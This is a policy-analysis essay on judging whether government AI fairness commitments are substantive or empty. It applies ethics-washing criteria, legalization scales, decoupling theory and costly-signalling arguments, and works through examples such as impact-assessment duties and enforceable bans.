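From 10 December 2026, Australia's privacy law will require many of the same agencies to publish information about automated decisions, including those made by simple rules. If agencies that disclosed little under the policy disclose much more under the law, without extra staff or money, a lack of capacity was probably not the reason they had disclosed so little.

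## How to tell a substantive commitment from an empty one

An audit can show whether officials kept a promise, but only after they have had time to act on it. Readers of a new AI policy want to know sooner whether its promise of fairness will constrain anybody, and they cannot tell this from how much the policy emphasises fairness. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises civil rights, national security and other goals, and makes clear that the score does not measure whether the policy would work.

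Three other tests come closer, although their authors designed them for ethics frameworks, company ethics offices and international agreements.

### Three tests designed for other purposes

In his 2018 essay on ethics-washing, Wagner wanted to separate "thick" approaches to designing and developing technology from "thin" ones. He argued that a thick approach needs at least:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in the technology
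- a way for independent outsiders to oversee the work
- openness about how and why its authors reach their decisions
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing those values over others
- an assurance that ethics will not replace fundamental rights or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict

These criteria mostly concern how people write and oversee a framework, and they don't require a deadline, budget or penalty. A ministry could consult widely, publish its reasons and appoint an independent panel, and still be free to ignore everything the panel recommended. Wagner called them minimum criteria, so a framework that fails them is probably weak, but others may meet them all and still be weak.

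In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) try to help outsiders recognise a "symbolic" ethics office, which advertises ethical values without promoting them in practice. They define ethics-washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. Their definition requires no evidence of intent, unlike Metzinger's, which depends on purpose.

On one account, an ethics office is more than symbolic if it has power, meaning that closing it would seriously disrupt the organisation. This requires the office to deal with uncertainties that matter to the organisation, to be hard to replace, and to do work that other units depend on. Google's short-lived AI council was unlikely to meet these conditions, because its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's developers could ignore. An investigator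 can look for signs of power, such as whether an office has the authority to refuse to approve a project and whether it has ever done so.

Even a powerful office can serve ethics-washing if it is too small for the organisation, applies its principles only when convenient, or helps to cover up misconduct.

Biddle and colleagues wrote about AI developers but think most of their argument applies to other organisations. For example, the technology secretary said that dropping its focus on bias changed nothing about the British AI Security Institute's work. If that is true, bias had never been central to that work.

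The third test is the oldest. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compared international agreements on three scales:

| Scale | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The text denies any intent to bind | An unconditional legal duty |
| Precision | Nobody can tell whether conduct complies | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain |
| Delegation | The parties bargain among themselves | A court makes binding decisions |

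An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and fairly precise, but gave almost no authority to an outside body. America's main antitrust statute is vague, but court rulings have made it precise. Abbott and colleagues therefore give obligation the most weight and precision the least.

Governments can also soften an obligation by qualifying its wording. The UN climate convention requires countries to act, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The American budget office similarly told agencies to monitor their AI "where feasible".

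A rule can rank high on all three scales and still demand little. For example, a statute could require every ministry to publish an annual statement containing the word "fair" and let a court punish those that don't. Abbott and colleagues left out how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it so that researchers could study those questions separately.

Strong wording is a poor guide to legal force in AI policy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded 382 provisions on the risks of general-purpose AI and found only 22 per cent of them in binding law. Most of the 94 requirements that used words such as "must" were not in binding law. Of 31 public bodies that governments had created or proposed specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a bill. These provisions concern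 severe risks from AI models, so the figures for fairness commitments may differ.

### Decoupling policy from practice

Even a binding text may not affect what people do. Organisations adopt policies that make them look modern and responsible, then carry on much as before. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, an idea that goes back to a 1977 article by Meyer and Rowan. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common one, between means and ends. A department that commits to testing for bias might never run a test, or might run every test and still treat people no more fairly.

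*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a gap between means and ends at a development charity. To reassure donors, its head office began counting how many people each project reached. Staff in Asia then copied projects that produced large numbers and avoided work whose effects were harder to count. They installed more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. "In the books it's a success story", the director for Asia said, but the staff considered it a failure.

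Ramoglou and colleagues also argue that policymakers sometimes promote a new practice in public while trusting organisations to understand that a show of compliance is enough. If so, an agency that fills in a form and changes nothing may be doing what its superiors wanted. This would be hard to prove, because policymakers are unlikely to write that expectation down.

Governments also adopt commitments without changing what they do. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, analysed government repression from 1976 to 1999 and concluded that states often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing. Guatemala had ratified the six most important treaties by 1992, yet abuses there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. The treaties were legally binding, but the committees that monitored them had no power to enforce them.

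### Why cheap promises reveal little

A promise is better evidence of a government's intentions if an insincere government would find it hard to make. Imagine 100 governments that are serious about fair AI and 100 that are not. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates:

| What a government does | Serious | Unserious | Share of these governments that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes principles | 95 | 85 | 95 of 180, or 53% |
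| Accepts binding outside audits | 70 | 10 | 70 of 80, or 87.5% |

Before a government does anything, the chance that it is serious about fairness and inclusion is 50 per cent. Publishing principles raises this only to about 53 per cent, because nearly all unserious governments publish them too. Accepting audits raises it from 50 to 87.5 per cent, because serious governments are seven times as likely as unserious ones to accept them.

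Of the 120 governments in the table that refuse audits, 30 (25 per cent) are serious and may refuse because they lack the staff or money. A refusal is therefore evidence that a government is insincere, but not proof. These chances also depend on how many governments are serious to begin with. If only one in five were, a government that accepted audits would have about a 64 per cent chance of being serious, instead of 87.5 per cent.

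A commitment's expense doesn't by itself show that it is substantive. A £10 million summit on fair AI costs a government the same whether or not it is serious about fairness, so holding one is weak evidence that it is. Binding audits are better evidence because, besides spending the money, a government that isn't serious risks bad results that it can't suppress.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI in 2023. It distinguishes four kinds:

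- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as when a government builds a facility for testing AI.
- *Installment costs* fall later, as with a promise of continuing checks.
- *Reducible costs* also fall at the start, but the government can recover some of them through what it does afterwards.

CSET counts public statements of AI policy as a way of tying hands, but a statement ties a government's hands only if somebody will penalize it for breaking its word. When Britain dropped its promise to test for bias, it faced criticism for a while but did not change course. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when their costs were high, but only those with reducible costs could when costs were low.

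A signal from one government is also no evidence of what the next will do. The officials who made American agencies compare results across groups may have been sincere, but their successors dropped the requirement about a year later. A well-designed statute, however, can constrain even a government that never believed in it. To judge whether a promise will last, readers should therefore examine the commitment itself as well as the people who made it.

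### Questions to ask about any commitment

A reader can apply the three tests and the theory of signals together by asking who owes what to whom, by when and with what money, who checks that it is done, what remedy there is if it isn't, and how hard the commitment is to repeal.

The parts about content and timing come from Abbott and colleagues' idea of precision. Money matters because an underfunded office can fail despite having power, as Biddle and colleagues showed. Wagner's independent oversight and Abbott and colleagues' delegation both concern who checks that a commitment is kept. The part about repeal reflects how easily a new American budget director replaced a binding memo.

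Policymakers often neglect verification. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that only one of the eight pledges gave the public any way to verify what companies had done, even though the pledges' stated aims included increasing public trust.

Three typical commitments show how to apply the questions. The first is a bare principle, "AI systems should treat all people fairly". Green quotes it from the technology industry, but it could come from many governments. The other two are invented and simplified. The second is a government memo that requires each department to assess how an AI system affects different groups before using it, and to publish the assessment. The third is a statute that bans employers from using AI that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

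| Question | Fairness principle | Impact-assessment duty | Enforceable ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Nobody in particular | Each department | Each employer |
| What do they owe? | "Fair" treatment, with no definition | A published assessment | Decisions free of unjustified disadvantage |
| To whom? | Everyone, but nobody can claim it | The office that issued the memo | Workers and job applicants |
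| By when? | No date | Before using the system | From the day the ban takes effect |
| With what money? | None | The department's existing budget | The employer's, plus a budget for the regulator |
| Checked by whom? | Nobody | The department itself, and anyone who reads the result | A regulator and the courts |
| With what remedy? | None | An order to finish the assessment | Fines, compensation and an order to stop |
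| How hard is it to repeal? | An official edits a web page | An official issues a new memo | Parliament has to vote |

The fairness principle is empty on every line. It would not even settle whether the British benefits model is fair to foreigners.

The assessment duty specifies who must act and when, but it only requires a department to produce a document. The department could publish a bad result and keep using the system, as an employer can under New York City's audit law. One more sentence would make the duty much stronger, such as a rule that no department may use a system with a large disparity until an outside body has accepted the reason for the disparity.

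The ban provides the best remedy and is the hardest to repeal, but compliance is hard to check because applicants cannot see how the software treats other applicants. The regulator could look for patterns if it had enough staff. If it could inspect only 20 of 10,000 employers a year, an employer could expect an inspection once every 500 years.

The assessment duty and the ban therefore work better together. Assessments produce evidence of discrimination, and the ban gives that evidence consequences.

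Adding up a point for each answer would be a mistake, because one gap can make the other answers irrelevant. A duty with a deadline and a generous budget will achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Other gaps matter less. For example, courts can gradually clarify a vague ban.

The remedy also doesn't have to be legal. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchasing of AI creates no enforceable duty, but an interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that those who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Firms comply because they want to win government contracts. Schwab and colleagues see something similar in finance, where a bank that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect questions at their next meeting. A reader who looked only for fines would wrongly dismiss both as empty.

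### Soft promises that harden into law

One objection is that this test undervalues weak promises that later lead to law. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that was binding but mostly vague. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding, but a later treaty turned much of it into legal obligations. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that soft agreements also have significant advantages of their own and that governments and campaigners often prefer them.

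Empty promises can also be useful to critics. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that ratifying human rights treaties often did little by itself, but campaigners improved how governments behaved by using the treaties' standards to press them. Campaigners can similarly cite a ministry's own fairness principle when they press it to act, which is harder once the ministry has deleted the principle.

These examples justify retaining weak promises, but not treating them as strong ones. They are mostly success stories, and many soft agreements never become binding. In AI, sometimes only the vocabulary of a soft agreement has passed into binding law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. A shared definition makes laws easier to compare, but does not by itself protect anyone from discrimination.

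A weak promise can also delay a stronger one. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that ratifying a treaty sometimes made a government look respectable enough to escape further pressure. Wagner saw a related problem in the European Commission's early approach to AI ethics. The Commission threatened stricter rules without specifying what would trigger them, so people's rights might have become enforceable only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

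A government that sincerely sees its principles as a first step can say when it will decide on a law and what evidence would persuade it. Britain set no firm date for the legal duty meant to back its fairness principle, so Parliament could not hold the government to a deadline.

### Duties that turn into box-ticking

Checkable duties carry a different risk, because people may pursue whatever the checker counts. Bromley and Powell warn that organisations under pressure to measure their performance become more complex, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. Ramoglou and colleagues exempt ethical principles from their criticism of measurement, but a bias audit expresses an ethical principle as a number, so people could pursue a good score at the expense of fairness.

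Suppose an employer's software advances 40 of every 100 men and 32 of every 100 women to an interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8, which meets the traditional American benchmark. If the interviewers then hire ten of those 40 men and two of those 32 women, the software still does well in an audit, but women are only a fifth as likely as men to get a job.

A precise rule can demand less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. An instruction to "drive slowly" might make them slow down, but a speed limit of 55 would not.

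Despite both examples, checkable duties are worth keeping, because a bare principle would not have helped the women either. It is better to combine a specific rule with a general one, as the founders of the European Economic Community did in competition law. They banned price-fixing by name, also prohibited agreements that distorted competition in ways they could not predict, and left the European Court to apply the broader rule. A fairness law could require a particular test of hiring software and also ban unjustified disadvantage in hiring as a whole. The employer in the example would pass the test but might still lose in court under the broader ban.

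### Relying on general discrimination law

Ministers in Britain and Australia have argued that existing law already covers discrimination by AI. If they are right, an empty AI principle does little harm, because existing law still protects people. Discrimination law does well on most of the questions because it binds employers and public bodies, gives victims a remedy and is hard to repeal. But like the invented ban, it works poorly unless someone other than the victims looks for the evidence.

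Empty principles might also weaken the law. *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) studied 46 documents from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The documents turned diversity and inclusion into technical tasks, such as building more varied datasets, and moved away from the civil rights reasons for pursuing them. They also left customers to decide whom these values should protect.

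Chi and colleagues compare this with the rise of diversity management in American companies in the 1980s. Lauren Edelman and other legal sociologists found that companies stretched "diversity" to include differences in lifestyle and dress, which diluted the aims of civil rights law. Edelman's wider theory is that organisations' own procedures can shape what people accept as legal compliance. If that happened with AI, a court might treat a company's fairness checklist as evidence that it had not discriminated.

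The study of AI documents covers three companies and relies on interpretation, so it does not show that government principles have this effect. But Wagner's criteria would help prevent it. A ministry could easily state that following its AI principles is no defence against a claim of discrimination.

### Dismissing sincere ethics too quickly

Some people who write bare principles mean them, and a test that labels their work empty may look like what Bietti called "ethics bashing". Biddle and colleagues accept that even an office without power could do some good. Its posters about social responsibility might prompt an engineer to think about a harm she would otherwise have missed.

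Calling a commitment empty is not a criticism of the people who wrote it. A civil servant may have fought for months to get one sentence about fairness into a strategy, and the sentence may still constrain nobody. She might welcome the criticism, because it gives her an argument for adding a deadline and a budget. Stronger rules also require ethical debate, since somebody has to decide which disadvantages are unjustified before a law can ban them. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) treats ethics and regulation as complementary.

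Critics can avoid many unfair accusations by asking the government about a commitment before calling it empty. Biddle and colleagues argue that an organisation that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer serious questions about them in good faith. A ministry that replies with the name of the responsible official, a budget and a date has given good evidence that its commitment is substantive. If it replies with only a link to its principles, or doesn't reply, critics have some reason to suspect ethics-washing, though an overworked office may not have had time to answer.
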